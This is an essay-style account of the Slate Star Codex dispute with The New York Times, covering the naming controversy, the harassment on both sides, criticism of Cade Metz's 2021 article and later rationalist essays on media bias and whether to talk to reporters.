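Alexander had never worked in the technology industry, but the Times's technology desk was handling the story. In his farewell post, he asked readers to write politely to the desk's editor, Pui-Wing Tam. He added that any "important tech person" with whom the section might want good relations should mention that. *Slate Star Codex EA and self reflection*, a post on an effective altruism forum, quotes the passage. In effect, Alexander was asking the industry to protect him by using its value as a source of news.

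Some of its members had wanted such a fight. Balaji Srinivasan, an investor who was already campaigning against what he called the corporate media, sent Alexander suggestions for dealing with journalists that Alexander joked would violate the Geneva Convention. Spiers, in *My New Band Is*, describes Srinivasan as a protégé of Peter Thiel who believed that Thiel had been right about Gawker. Thiel, whose foundation had been the Singularity Institute's largest donor, had secretly paid for the lawsuit that bankrupted Gawker, a gossip site, in 2016. Spiers was Gawker's founding editor and declared her conflicts of interest at length. People with this history already complained about the power of reporters, and they saw the dispute over Alexander's surname as another example of it.

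Various technology figures then began a campaign to refuse interviews to the Times. A reader on Aaronson's blog had already urged people, in a list of practical steps, to refuse to talk to any of the newspaper's reporters and to say why. The boycott went well beyond the petition's request, which concerned one name in one article. It was also directly relevant to coverage of AI, which was part of Metz's beat. Some of the rhetoric escalated too. *Doxxing Scott Alexander is Profoundly Illiberal* (Rothschild, 2020), an essay by the director of an American think tank, had a subtitle about totalitarianism "applied one person at a time".

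On 9 July The New Yorker published the best-known account of the affair, Gideon Lewis-Kraus's *Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley's War Against the Media* (Lewis-Kraus, 2020). Its subheading called Alexander "a mascot and martyr" in a struggle against the Times. The economist David Friedman, a frequent commenter on Slate Star Codex, had told the Free Beacon in June that many people now thought the press "dangerously irresponsible". In a short notice, *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy*, he nevertheless called Lewis-Kraus's article "long, perceptive, reasonably fair". He said the article mostly criticised the overreaction of some people in Silicon Valley and treated it as part of a broader conflict between technology and the media.

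The New Yorker article also left out Alexander's surname. This is some evidence that a serious magazine could write about him at length without it, although Lewis-Kraus was covering the dispute over the name, and printing it would have meant taking a side. De Marco (2020), in *Scooped*, reported that the blog's readers on Reddit mostly liked the article, while users of the technology forum Hacker News were divided. Aaronson, in *A grand anticlimax*, praised it for letting Alexander speak in his own voice for a few uninterrupted sentences. But Metz told ZMD, "I didn't think The New Yorker was fair to my point of view."

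An editor and Alexander could have settled the dispute over his surname if either had given way. But investors made it a test of whether reporters have too much power over the people they write about, which the two of them could not settle. After that, the Times could not leave the name out without seeming to yield to a pressure campaign, and Alexander's supporters could not treat its inclusion as one department's mistake, which is more or less what he thought it was.

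### Harassment and the return

The campaign reached people who had little say in the decision. Alexander had directed somewhere between hundreds and thousands of emails to a Times editor's work inbox, assuming that the editor would have staff to sort them. When he apologised in January, he said the inbox belonged to "some normal person". He had not named Metz in the farewell post, but according to Aaronson the reporter's name was already easy to find on the blog's Reddit forum. Aaronson named Metz in his own post in June, and told commenters that sending him invective would be wrong and would not help. A commenter on that post called Metz a "malicious troll".

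People harassed Alexander too. That September, he wrote on Slate Star Codex that they were posting his real name "all over Twitter" and that his own protest had probably helped spread it. Others called his employer and tried to get him fired. He had heard nothing from the Times, though in August it had asked an acquaintance of his for another interview. He now thought staying anonymous was "a losing battle". He and his employer agreed that he would leave gradually, partly because he did not think he could do psychotherapy well as a public figure. The newsletter company Substack made him what he called an extremely generous offer, and he liked the idea of belonging to a large group that promised to defend its writers.

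Alexander returned on 21 January 2021 with Astral Codex Ten and signed the first post with his full name, Scott Siskind. He had lost a five-figure sum in advertising and donations and had left his job, and he was opening a small practice that aimed to treat uninsured patients for a quarter of the usual price. He believed that the Times had dropped the article, and wrote that he had "no remaining beef" with the newspaper. The article appeared the following month and could use the name he had already made public. His *Statement on New York Times Article* accused the newspaper of retaliating against him, but also asked readers not to cause trouble for the reporter. He wrote that doing so would be wrong and that he suspected Metz had not wanted to write the piece.

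## The New York Times article of February 2021

The Times published Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", on 13 February 2021, about three weeks after Alexander had returned under his full name. Metz introduced Slate Star Codex as the centre of a group that tried to re-examine the world through careful thought, and called the writing "erudite, funny, strange and astoundingly verbose". He also credited the blog with attracting an unusually wide range of commenters. His main claim, which Robby Soave quotes in Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says*, was that the blog had been "a window into the Silicon Valley psyche". Technology companies make decisions that eventually affect millions of people, so outsiders have good reason to understand how their leaders think. Metz believed those leaders were still deciding what should be "off limits for all of us".

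### Who read the blog

Metz cited the blog's readers as evidence of its influence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told him the blog was essential reading among "the people inventing the future". Paul Graham, who founded the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, had endorsed it, and Patrick Collison of Stripe read it. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz followed it on Twitter, which is much weaker evidence than Altman's statement.

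Noah Smith compared this list with the size of the industry in Noahpinion's *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists* (2021). The Bay Area had about 387,000 technology workers. If the blog had four times as many regular readers as the 8,000 who answered Alexander's survey, and all of them worked in Bay Area technology, they would make up only 8.3 percent of that workforce. Since about 40 percent of the respondents worked in the computer industry, a more realistic ceiling is around 3 percent. Smith added that the internet industry gave 92 percent of its political donations to Democrats in 2020, which is hard to reconcile with a decade of right-wing influence.

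But a blog can still matter to a few people at the top even if most engineers have never opened it, and Smith accepted that Altman and Graham were big fans. In 2024, Metz added support for this point by reminding ZMD that OpenAI's response to Elon Musk's lawsuit had mentioned Slate Star Codex.

Metz was more worried about some of the blog's other readers. He quoted David Friedman on the civil conversations there among people of every political and religious view, then wrote that the voices "also included white supremacists and neo-fascists". He next cited Friedman as saying that only "social justice warriors" had struggled to be heard. The essayist Tanner Greer wrote one of the longest analyses of the affair, *The Framers and the Framed*, for The Scholar's Stage. A commenter there, evidently Friedman, complained that a careless reader would take the sentence about white supremacists as a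 paraphrase of something he had said.

Soave thought Metz had offered almost no proof of this beyond Alexander's link to the blog of Nick Land, a British philosopher whose writings on race appeal to white nationalists. Soave and Aaronson excused the link because Land had been known mainly for writing about AI before he turned to neoreaction. That excuse looks weak, because a commenter on ZMD's interview identified the linked site as Xenosystems, where Land wrote as a neoreactionary. Smith, who thought the article was badly wrong about the industry, accepted that there had been Nazis in the comment section.

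It is harder to tell how many such people there were, or whether the blog moved other readers towards their views. Aaronson summed up the article's thesis as rationalism being a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. The article did not include his comments to Metz that rationalism could also lead people away from extremism, and that Alexander's patience with right-wing arguments had persuaded some readers not to vote for Donald Trump.

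The article gave AI risk little space. Metz called Yudkowsky a "polemicist and self-described AI researcher". He also wrote that Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, shared the rationalists' belief that AI could turn against humanity, and so felt they were among the few people prepared to build it safely. This was important because it meant the worry had influenced the founders of a leading AI company. But Metz used the belief to explain the founders' confidence and did not ask whether it might be true. Aaronson thought the wording made a concern for safety sound "vaguely sinister". He also objected that Metz had left out the recognised AI experts, such as Stuart Russell, who credit Yudkowsky with a central role in AI safety.

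Greer, who thought AI risk absurd, was surprised that Metz had not attacked the idea. In a footnote, he wrote that a critic should have gone after the rationalists for asking people to donate part of their income to "stopping Skynet", the murderous computer in the Terminator films. He guessed that the subject was so far outside the newspaper's usual storylines that it "did not even register". This guess goes too far. Metz mentioned the rationalists' belief and knew the subject well, since he was about to publish *Genius Makers*, a book about AI researchers, but he gave the space to something else.

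### Two sentences about Charles Murray

Critics most often cited a passage about the political scientist Charles Murray. Metz wrote that in one post Alexander "aligned himself with Charles Murray", who had "proposed a link between race and I.Q." in the book *The Bell Curve*. In the next sentence, Metz reported that in another post Alexander pointed out that Murray believes Black people "are genetically less intelligent than white people".

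The show notes for *Patrons Only*, an episode of the journalist Jesse Singal's podcast, link to both posts. In the first, from May 2016, Alexander placed himself in one quadrant of a chart of opinions about poverty and wrote that Murray was the only public figure he could think of who shared it. Both men doubted that "the 55 year old Kentucky trucker can be taught to code", and both wanted to guarantee poor people a basic income. Another blog, Assistant Village Idiot (2016), linked to the post the next day, and one of its readers quoted the paragraph in a comment. The wording matches what Alexander quoted in his defence five years later, so he does not seem to have changed it.

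In the second post, *Against Murderism*, Alexander (2017) argued that the word "racism" lumps together several different things, such as an irrational hatred of a race and a belief about one. He tried out the definitions on cases such as Fiona, who wants to divide the United States into racial territories but works happily with black separatists.

Both of Metz's sentences are true, since Alexander did align himself with Murray on something and did report what Murray believed. But a reader who does not follow the links will probably conclude that Alexander agrees with Murray about race, because people reasonably assume that when a journalist mentions one fact about Murray, that fact is relevant to the point. Metz could have written that Alexander and Murray, who is best known for a book on race and IQ, agreed that the government should guarantee poor people an income. That would have taken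 about as many words and left a very different impression, so lack of space does not explain his choice.

Alexander called the passage "a weirdly brazen type of falsehood", but later in the same statement said he did not want to accuse the newspaper of lying, exactly. He compared its truthfulness to that of a joke summary of *The Wizard of Oz* in which a girl kills the first person she meets, then joins three strangers to kill again.

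Alexander overstated his case slightly when he said that he and Murray had agreed on an "unrelated" position. In his paragraph on poverty, he wrote, "Neither he nor I would dare reduce all class differences to heredity", which suggests that heredity accounts for some of them. That is closer to the subject of *The Bell Curve* than an ordinary argument for a basic income would be, and Aaronson called the position "hereditarian leftism". Still, the paragraph does not mention race. One commenter on ZMD's interview thought many Times readers would have disliked it anyway, and wondered why Metz had not simply quoted it.

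Matthew Yglesias, a political writer and co-founder of Vox, also found the choice odd. He pointed out in the Slow Boring post *In defense of interesting writing on controversial topics* that Alexander had said genuinely controversial things about race. In one post, Alexander imagined that the five million people who took part in the Black Lives Matter campaign on Twitter had stopped police from ever again harming an unarmed black person. He counted 100 lives saved a year for 20 years, or 2,000 lives, which is 1/2,500 of a life per participant. He estimated that a one-dollar donation to the Against Malaria Foundation would save the same fraction of a life. Many readers would find the comparison offensive, and Metz could have quoted it without misrepresenting what Alexander thought.

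A separate dispute concerns whether the inference about Alexander's views on race is correct. After the article appeared, Topher Brennan posted screenshots of an email that Alexander had apparently written in 2014. Newcomer's *Weekend reading* reports that Brennan said they were "100% real". Alexander declined to comment. Some commenters on ZMD's interview thought the email showed that he did agree with Murray, and that Metz had therefore told readers the truth, but with poor evidence. Others thought it showed only deference to expert opinion, and noted that Alexander had said he never read *The Bell Curve*.

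The email does not justify the passage, because Metz did not cite it and readers could judge only what he printed. If he had good evidence that Alexander held the view, he could have said so directly and explained how he knew. If his sources had spoken off the record, he could have looked for confirmation or left the matter out. Another commenter suggested, more charitably, that Metz was trying to show how Alexander made room for disreputable ideas without staking his own credibility on them. That was a fair subject for a reporter, but readers could hardly have recognised it without being told what the two posts were about.

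### Feminists, women in technology and Peter Thiel

Metz also wrote that Alexander had described some feminists as "something close to Voldemort", the villain of the Harry Potter books. Alexander replied that his 2014 comparison was about a specific group, whom he accused of taunting people until they were traumatised and suicidal. Hostile writers had quoted it so often that, by 2017, he had crossed it out and asked people to stop taking it out of context. Metz was entitled to quote the sentence anyway, and "some feminists" is accurate. But readers would probably have given the quotation less weight if they had known that Alexander had crossed it out, which Metz could have mentioned in a few words.

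The third complaint concerned women in technology. Alexander had argued that discrimination by technology companies was not the main reason they employed so few women, because most girls had lost interest in computing by high school. He cited high school computer science classes that were about 80 percent male, roughly the same share as at the big companies. He had also written that his research suggested "no average gender difference in ability", and he said the Times had praised the same studies.

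This was partly a dispute about why girls leave, rather than about what Alexander had written. Spiers objected that "lose interest" suggests girls simply get bored, when other people actively discourage them and punish them more heavily for failure. She thought the blog gave these social explanations too little weight. Both could be right about the figures, since the ratio in a high school class shows when girls leave but not why. A fair article could have criticised Alexander on this point after explaining what he had argued.

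Metz made a plainer mistake about James Damore, an engineer whom Google fired over a memo. He compared Alexander's writing with the memo, which he said attributed the low number of women in technical jobs to "biological differences, not anything else". According to Soave, Damore had used phrases such as "may in part explain". Metz's sentence is an exception to Aaronson's verdict that the article made no false statements and misled through word choice and omission.

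Alexander's last complaint was about guilt by association, especially with Peter Thiel. He said he had met Thiel once, at a party, and exchanged about two sentences with him. He had never met the other right-wing figures in the article, although he had condemned one of them in a 30,000-word post and later corresponded with him about whether the post was fair. Alexander described himself as a Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden.

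Alexander's answer is a good reply to any suggestion that he belonged to Thiel's circle. It is a weaker reply to the article's broader point about the community, since Thiel's foundation had funded the Singularity Institute and Thiel's protégé Balaji Srinivasan had offered Alexander advice on fighting the press. These connections justified questions about money and influence, but they were weak evidence of what Alexander believed.

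### Kelsey Piper's advice

Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist and rationalist, talked to Metz by telephone while he was reporting the article. He wrote that he promised her rigour and fairness, but that she thought "discussing both critics and supporters could be unfair" and had told him to "somehow prove statistically which side was right".

In 2024, Piper gave ZMD her own account of her discussion with Metz about whether Slate Star Codex was a gateway to right-wing extremism. She told him that she "wasn't a huge fan of 'both sides' journalism", in which a reporter finds one person for each opinion, and that journalists had a duty to work out the truth. She suggested he look at the blog's annual reader surveys, surveys of other people, or traffic to right-wing sites.

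The two versions describe recognisably the same conversation. In Metz's, a rationalist objects to his hearing from critics and demands a statistical proof that sounds faintly ridiculous, while in Piper's, a fellow journalist suggests ways to check a factual claim that would badly damage the people it was about. Her suggestions would not have settled the question, because a survey can show that some of a blog's readers hold extreme views without showing where they got them, but they would have given Times readers more evidence than a quotation from each side. Smith used Alexander's survey in just this way on the day the article came out.

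Metz told ZMD that the paraphrase was fair, that he had "checked everything with her" before publication, and that Piper complained only afterwards. If he read her those sentences and she agreed to them, her later objection is much weaker. Piper does not mention the check in her statement, and neither has published notes from the call.

### Metz's defence

In the same conversation, Metz defended the Murray passage, saying that "what I wrote was true", but acknowledged that people could interpret it in different ways. He said that the community often discussed race and intelligence, and that Alexander himself did so, with a certain "dancing around those areas". He also said that a great deal of unpublished reporting supported the story. He thought that people who worried about where such discussions could lead should be heard alongside those who defended them.

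The point about critics is strong. A profile that quoted only admirers would have been worse, and the blog's tolerance for offensive ideas was a legitimate subject. Metz also noticed the irony, which ZMD conceded, that some of the people who thought he should have stayed away from the topic believed in discussing everything.

But ZMD was complaining that the article had turned a post about poverty into evidence about race, not asking Metz to avoid the topic. Metz's defence did not address that complaint. Fact-checking doesn't answer it either, because each sentence was correct when compared with the linked post. The reporting behind the story may have been good, but readers could not see it and had to rely on the examples Metz chose.

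### Malice or a familiar story

Spiers largely defended the article. She had once edited The New York Observer, which ran the 2012 cover story on LessWrong. She said its owner, Jared Kushner, had asked her for hit pieces and she had refused. In 17 years of journalism, she had seen an editor order a deliberately negative piece only once, for a small tabloid item about a celebrity. She thought that people new to press coverage notice only the unflattering parts of a profile and assume the reporter dislikes them. She wrote that the Times was not thinking about Alexander at all and that Metz was probably working on six other stories. She granted that the article missed the depth of the blog, which she read herself, and blamed the article's length.

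She is persuasive about how newsrooms usually work, but this case was unusual because of the staff argument and the cancelled subscriptions of the previous summer. Some people at the newspaper had certainly been thinking about Alexander.

Will Wilkinson, a policy writer whom Greer lists among the newspaper's defenders, asked readers to imagine the affair from Metz's side. Metz had set out to write an ordinary profile. Then Alexander deleted his blog, and many strangers sent Metz abuse, some of them sharing his address and telephone number on Twitter. Wilkinson argued that a reporter in that position would naturally wonder what Alexander was so afraid his patients might read. Alexander's posts on race and feminism were an obvious possibility, so Metz had a reason to write about them without wanting revenge. Wilkinson admitted that he was guessing at Metz's thoughts. His theory explains why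 Metz chose these subjects, but not why he left out what the Murray post was about.

Yglesias thought the article was terrible but also thought Alexander's view of it was too conspiratorial. He reconstructed its reasoning as a faulty syllogism: influential people in Silicon Valley read the blog, the blog contained views on race and gender that progressives reject, and therefore Silicon Valley is a hotbed of racism and sexism. That conclusion is cruder than anything Metz wrote about the industry, though a hurried reader might come away with something close to it. Yglesias would have written about effective altruism instead, since he thought telling people to stop giving to their churches and buy malaria nets was far more radical. He showed little enthusiasm for the community's concern with human extinction, so even a sympathetic critic was not asking for more about AI.

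Greer agreed with Spiers that talk of a "hit job" was silly, and blamed framing. He argued that a reporter has to simplify twice, first when deciding whom to interview and what to ask, and again when fitting the results onto a page. This is unavoidable, but it becomes a problem when the reporter arrives with a ready-made story that does not fit the subject. A reporter who expects internet subcultures to resemble Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in video games, will keep seeing that resemblance.

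He thought the Times was especially prone to this, and quoted a former editor there, Michael Cieply. Cieply recalled that reporters tried to match their stories to what people inside called "the narrative", and sometimes had to plan a narrative for their beat a year ahead. But Cieply joined as the film editor in 2004 and published his account in 2016, so it is only indirect evidence about a technology article in 2021. A commenter on ZMD's interview provided more direct evidence, a transcript of Metz interviewing Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's former president, in August 2020. Another commenter, who had read it, complained that Metz repeatedly asked how various people had met Thiel and showed no curiosity about GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model. This fits Greer's theory, although Metz may have saved his questions about AI for other people.

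Greer, who had helped organise the petition for Alexander, argued more broadly that a staff job at the Times was itself a form of power, and that reporters who saw themselves as challenging the powerful often forgot this. In his view, an article like this might be a few hours of routine work for a reporter, but for its subjects it was a once-in-a-lifetime event, and it would appear whenever someone searched for them. He had little sympathy for editors who received angry emails, because he saw no other practical way to keep them honest.

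He was right that the two sides had unequal reach, but anger is a poor check on that imbalance. The emails and abuse went to particular people, including an editor and a reporter whose home address strangers had shared, for decisions the newspaper had made as an institution. Metz's article also showed that some of the community's allies had more power than its ordinary members.

### A plan to pursue a reporter

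In 2013 the technology news site TechCrunch published an article on links between neoreactionaries, rationalists and Silicon Valley. The neoreactionary writer Curtis Yarvin exchanged emails about it with Srinivasan, who said that they could not let that kind of story gain traction. According to the Times article, as reprinted by Boing Boing, Srinivasan suggested that if things got hot it might be interesting to "sic the Dark Enlightenment audience on a single vulnerable hostile reporter" ("Dark Enlightenment" is another name for neoreaction). The idea was that these readers would publish the reporter's private details and send hostile material to the reporter's advertisers, friends and contacts.

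Boing Boing criticized the article as a mess overall, but treated this email as an important story that Metz had buried. Srinivasan had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in Substack, where Alexander now published. Reporters who had seen strangers share Metz's address had reason to find the email alarming, and it gave them grounds for distrust at least as solid as the rationalists'.

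Srinivasan's email shows that at least one powerful ally of the community's cause had considered intimidating a journalist seven years before the dispute over Alexander's name, and anyone who thought reporters were inventing the hostility should have taken that into account. It is not evidence against rationalists in general, because Srinivasan was writing to a neoreactionary about a neoreactionary audience. Nothing in the passage suggests that Alexander knew of the idea or that anyone carried it out. Thiel apparently took part in the discussion too, and Boing Boing understood the Times to imply that he disagreed.

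### The charge of retaliation

Alexander believed that the Times had misrepresented him to punish him for his protest. People he described as "in the know" had warned him that the paper would publish something as negative as possible once it had an excuse. In January he had written that he had no remaining quarrel with the Times, so the article changed his mind.

The change in the article's subject is the best evidence for Alexander's side. Metz had told Aaronson in June that he wanted to write about the rationalists partly because of their early warnings about COVID-19. The published article never mentioned that they had been right, though the pandemic had by then made their warnings more impressive. Alexander had also heard that Metz began seeking out his critics after the deletion. The Times published the article soon after Alexander's return, when it no longer had to decide whether to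 expose his name. The misleading passages also all erred in the same direction, which is less likely if haste alone caused them.

Deleting the blog may simply have given Metz a better story, as Alexander's contacts in the news business had suggested. A reporter following that story would look for critics and might well drop the pandemic. A frame about Silicon Valley and the far right would also push every error in the same direction. Alexander never named the people who had warned him or said how they knew, and no message, draft or account from inside the newspaper has shown an editor asking for a harsher article. Aaronson, who had spent many hours helping Metz, could not tell which choices were Metz's and which were his editors'.

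Alexander also suspected that Metz had written the article reluctantly and under pressure. Metz's remarks to ZMD in 2024 count against this. He said he had tried really hard to give an accurate view of the community, "and I feel like I succeeded".

Early notes or drafts would be the best test of the retaliation charge, because they would show whether the far-right theme came before or after the blog's deletion on 22 June 2020. Piper remembers a telephone call in which she and Metz discussed whether the blog was a gateway to extremism, but she does not say when it took place or who raised the question. If Metz raised it before the deletion, he was pursuing the theme before the newspaper had anything to retaliate for.

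## Theories of media bias and the advice to stay silent, 2021 and 2022

When the Times article appeared, Scott Aaronson criticised it at length but said he would keep talking to journalists, even Metz. Two days later, in *On standing up sans backbone*, he changed his mind about Metz. He wrote that helping him again, even with an article about quantum computing, would reward "journalistic practices that are making the world worse". He would first need to know what part the editors had played, and how the rationalists' early warnings about COVID-19, the original reason for the article, came to be left out. He still planned to talk to other reporters often.

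Aaronson's readers had changed his mind. One of them described the new policy as tit for tat, in which a source helps reporters by default but stops helping one who has broken trust. The same reader thought that Aaronson's quotes had helped Alexander somewhat, and that Metz would probably have written the article without them. Another, who had moved to YouTube to get away from editors, blamed editors for most slanted articles but thought that refusing to help was the only way a source could show disapproval. Refusal is a mild penalty, since Metz could easily find another expert on quantum computing, but it has a clear target and does the public very little harm.

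Over the next two years, some rationalists developed a theory of how news organisations mislead people, and others advised members of the community not to talk to reporters at all.

### Why experts say so little

In early 2021 a journalist wrote to Alexander about trying to cover the pandemic as well as the best bloggers did, including Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist who published long weekly posts on COVID-19. The journalist had trouble finding sources. Alexander explained in *Journalism and legible expertise* that reporters usually can't write "here's what I think". They need a recognised expert to say it in an interview, and the experts were afraid to.

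Suppose an epidemiologist thinks a claim is hard to judge but probably false. A reporter who wants to write that all epidemiologists are idiots for believing the claim can trim the interview until the epidemiologist seems to believe it. Sources don't usually see the article beforehand, so careful experts either decline interviews or say something so vague and reassuring that no amount of trimming can change how it sounds. Newspapers then print these vague statements, and the more interesting opinions appear on Twitter.

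Alexander believed that only "a few bad apples" among reporters did this, but that sources could not tell which ones. Within weeks of the Times article, he was recruiting sources for the press, offering to put willing epidemiologists in touch with his correspondent. His essay relies on one journalist's account, but it describes a plausible cycle in which experts who have read bad coverage stop talking, and reporters who can't reach them produce more bad coverage. Researchers with complicated views about AI have the same reason to be cautious.

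### Bounded distrust

Alexander published his main essay on the subject, *Bounded Distrust*, in January 2022. He asked readers to imagine a liberal who distrusts Fox News and sees it report, with live footage, that a gunman has shot twenty people at Yankee Stadium. Alexander said the liberal should believe the report because Fox, though biased, does not invent mass shootings or dub a false name over a police press conference. He argued that biased outlets work under rules, some of which they can break with only a little more complaint from the people who always complain, while breaking others would cause an enormous scandal. He concluded that a reader who can tell the two kinds of rules apart can learn a lot from a source that is often misleading.

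Alexander also gave an example for conservatives, using two Washington Post stories. One, which he thought was calculated to mislead, suggested that Abraham Lincoln was friendly with Karl Marx and admired his ideas. The other reported that nobody had rigged the 2020 election. Alexander thought a conservative could reject the first and accept the second, because hardly anyone had checked the Lincoln story, while every major institution had examined the election.

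The theory also covers what experts leave unsaid. Swedish researchers who found that immigrants committed a disproportionate share of some crimes faced misconduct proceedings, partly because they could not explain how their work would "improve integration". Yet Alexander had never heard an expert say outright that the finding was false. He concluded that experts will obstruct an unwelcome result but are much less likely to assert a clear falsehood. He therefore thought a petition from climatologists saying that people are warming the planet was good evidence for the claim.

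Alexander compared this skill to the way Soviet citizens read announcements about the harvest. If the government called the harvest "good" rather than "glorious", experienced readers prepared for hunger. Others took the word at face value, suffered for it, and eventually stopped believing anything the government said. Alexander did not blame them, because he thought people who can't work out the rules may be safer distrusting everything than believing everything.

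### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz answered Alexander on 3 February with *On Bounded Distrust*. He agreed that sources follow unwritten rules, that some rules are more serious to break than others, and that a conspicuous lack of direct statements is often strong evidence. But he thought that the rules had largely held in 1995, that a person might plausibly have believed in them in 2015, and that by 2022 outlets mostly ignored them.

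Mowshowitz's explanation was that outlets are punished for standing out. If several make the same misleading claim, each is punished little, while a journalist who keeps to the old standards may suffer for failing to support what he called the Narrative, the storyline that the outlet and its allies favour. He also thought an outlet might knowingly sacrifice its credibility when the stakes were high enough, which he called using the "One Time", after a poker player's joke about being owed a single lucky card.

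He therefore wanted readers to weigh each report separately rather than apply a fixed rule. He believed the Yankee Stadium story almost completely because it was specific, easy to disprove and supported by footage, and because a mass shooting does not suit Fox's politics. If the left-leaning channel MSNBC reported a mass shooting somewhere without cameras, he would be about 95 percent sure the report was true, since MSNBC had a motive to call an incident a mass shooting.

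The two men differed most over experts. Mowshowitz thought the climatologists' petition showed only that scientists gained by signing it. He accepted that people were warming the planet, but on other evidence. He pointed to the pandemic, when officials and scientists first said that masks did not work for the general public, then that all masks worked, and then that cloth masks did not. He regarded these claims as direct lies about checkable facts.

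Mowshowitz compared 1995 with 2022 from his own impressions and did not measure how often newspapers misled people in either year. The pandemic is also an awkward test of reporters' honesty, because a reporter who accurately passes on an expert's mistake has not broken any rule of the kind Alexander described. Liberal Currents' *Can We Afford Freedom of Press in a Pandemic?* defends many reporters by arguing that, at worst, they repeated the views of experts who, well into February 2020, were doing badly themselves. Mowshowitz could therefore be right about the experts without having shown that newsrooms had changed.

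The disagreement was smaller in practice than it looked. Mowshowitz expected that he and Alexander would reason about a real story in nearly the same way. He thought Alexander should allow more for a recent decline in standards, and expected Alexander to say that Mowshowitz was allowing too much.

### Reading one sentence

Both men discussed the Washington Post's article about Lincoln. It quotes some of his remarks on labour and says that if they sound like Marx, "that might be because Lincoln was regularly reading Karl Marx". A reader using the theory would take the sentence apart like this:

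1. **Separate the claims.** Somebody could check whether Lincoln regularly read Marx. The words "might be" protect the more interesting claim, that Marx influenced him.
2. **Look for the weakest fact that would make the sentence defensible.** Marx wrote for a newspaper that Lincoln read. Mowshowitz remarked that by this standard he had been a reader of the columnist William Safire as a child, because he read The New York Times.
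3. **Imagine the sentence the writer would have preferred.** A letter in which Lincoln praised Marx's economics would have made a far better story. Since the article does not mention one, the writer probably had nothing like it.
4. **Keep what is left.** Lincoln may well have seen some of Marx's reports on foreign wars. The sentence gives no good reason to think that they shaped his politics.

A published rebuttal supports this reading. Its author found no evidence that Lincoln had absorbed Marx's economic theories and thought Lincoln probably did not know who Marx was. Mowshowitz believed that every statement in the article except the headline was literally true, and compared its use of association to the Times's treatment of Alexander.

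But both men knew the answer before they published their readings. Alexander told Mowshowitz that he was not confident he would have seen through the article without the rebuttal. Mowshowitz made a mistake in reading a Post column that compared 473 questionable ballots in the 2020 election with 25.6 million votes. He first listed that comparison among the facts a reader could rely on, then corrected it when he realised that the Associated Press had not examined all 25.6 million.

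### Readers who find what they expect

The theory's main weakness is that readers can treat almost anything as a clue. A reporter may have left out a fact to hide it, but may also never have heard it, or an editor may have cut it for space. In a shorter guide from January 2023, *How to Bounded Distrust*, Mowshowitz told readers that "every word is present for a reason" and that an article relies on flimsy associations with bad people only when its writer had nothing better.

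That last rule fails in the case rationalists knew best. It implies that Metz had no stronger material than the passage linking Alexander with Charles Murray, but Yglesias had pointed to posts about race that Metz could have quoted accurately and to greater effect. Reporters sometimes choose weak evidence over stronger evidence, so a weak article does not prove that its subject is innocent.

A LessWrong reader who knew almost nothing about the subject tried Mowshowitz's guide on a Reuters report about supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's former president, who had stormed government buildings. The reader thought that the resulting interpretation looked like a "batshit crazy conspiracy theory". The report did not mention frightened or injured staff, which by the guide's rules suggested that the buildings were empty. A commenter supported this inference with a Vox article saying that Congress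 was in recess.

One success and one apparent failure prove little, and without results from a proper experiment, it is hard to tell whether a confident reader is also skilled. Another commenter proposed an experiment in which volunteers would apply the rules to unfamiliar articles, compare their readings, and then investigate what had really happened. Later volunteers would test a revised list of rules against the original.

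Alexander called his claim to know how far people will bend the truth "playing with fire", and Mowshowitz admitted that he was unsure where the lines were. He added that these lines shift, because once enough people learn that officials say "good" when they mean "bad", the officials start using a stronger word.

### Misleading by selection

In December 2022 Alexander made a narrower claim, that the media very rarely lie. He argued that they seldom make up facts, and that they mislead people by choosing true facts that support a story and leaving out those that would weaken it. He answered readers' counterexamples in *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media Very Rarely Lying*.

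Several of Alexander's examples came from Infowars, a conspiracy site whose owner, Alex Jones, had claimed that the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook school was a hoax. One Infowars article relied on an FBI report that listed no murders in the town that year. The report was real, but its table used figures from local police, and state police had investigated the shooting. Alexander treated the Times's reporting before the Iraq war the same way. The newspaper accurately described the claims of an Iraqi defector who said he had worked on secret weapons sites, but the defector was apparently lying.

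He used these examples, without defending either outlet, to show that governments and websites can't remove misinformation simply by banning false statements, because somebody still has to judge which facts matter and which sources to believe. Most of the objections to his examples don't refute that point.

Alexander's claim that the media "very rarely" lies depends heavily on his definition of lying. Under that definition, an outlet can repeat any falsehood without lying as long as somebody else said it first. The Infowars headline claimed that the FBI "says no one killed at Sandy Hook", but the FBI did not say that. The headline was based on a zero in a table of local police figures. Political Wire (2019) also reported that Josh Owens, a former Infowars employee, had admitted in The New York Times to inventing stories about Islamic law in the United States. "The information did not meet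 our expectations, so we made it up," Owens wrote. One confession does not refute "very rarely", but it shows a limit of Alexander's method. He looked for a real document or speaker behind each article, which would not necessarily expose a reporter who invented what happened on a trip.

Richard Hanania, a political commentator, drew a conclusion from the argument that was more favorable to the press. In *Why the Media is Honest and Good*, he called the American media one of the country's most honest institutions, despite serious flaws. If outlets rarely invent facts, readers can reasonably trust them more than they do. But the same theory is also a reason to be wary of giving interviews, because a reporter can quote every word correctly and still mislead.

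### From reading the news to refusing interviews

Mowshowitz told readers to assume that reporters would lie to them about a story's subject if the lie was worth more than keeping the source, and to remember this "if you are about to be a source". His short guide compares reporters to police officers, who may lie during an investigation, and says that both often do, but it gives no example of a reporter lying. When an article changes direction, as Metz's did, the people who helped with it can believe the reporter lied to them even if the reporter was sincere at the start.

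The advice to stay silent predated the theories of media bias. Yudkowsky had distrusted reporters since at least 2008, and effective altruists had argued since about 2017 that news articles were too short to convey their ideas accurately. The essays of 2022 gave people who already avoided reporters a more general reason to do so.

*Some ideas for interacting with reporters*, a LessWrong post prompted partly by the Times affair, suggested that sources negotiate with reporters. A source could refuse an interview unless the reporter agreed in writing to link to the source's own account, and could offer competing reporters the same deal. The post also proposed, mostly as a joke, giving forecasts so absurdly exact that careful readers would check them, such as "Human-Level AI in 3100-3200 Years, No Sooner, No Later!" A commenter replied that a journalist would drop the odd number and keep the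 alarming part.

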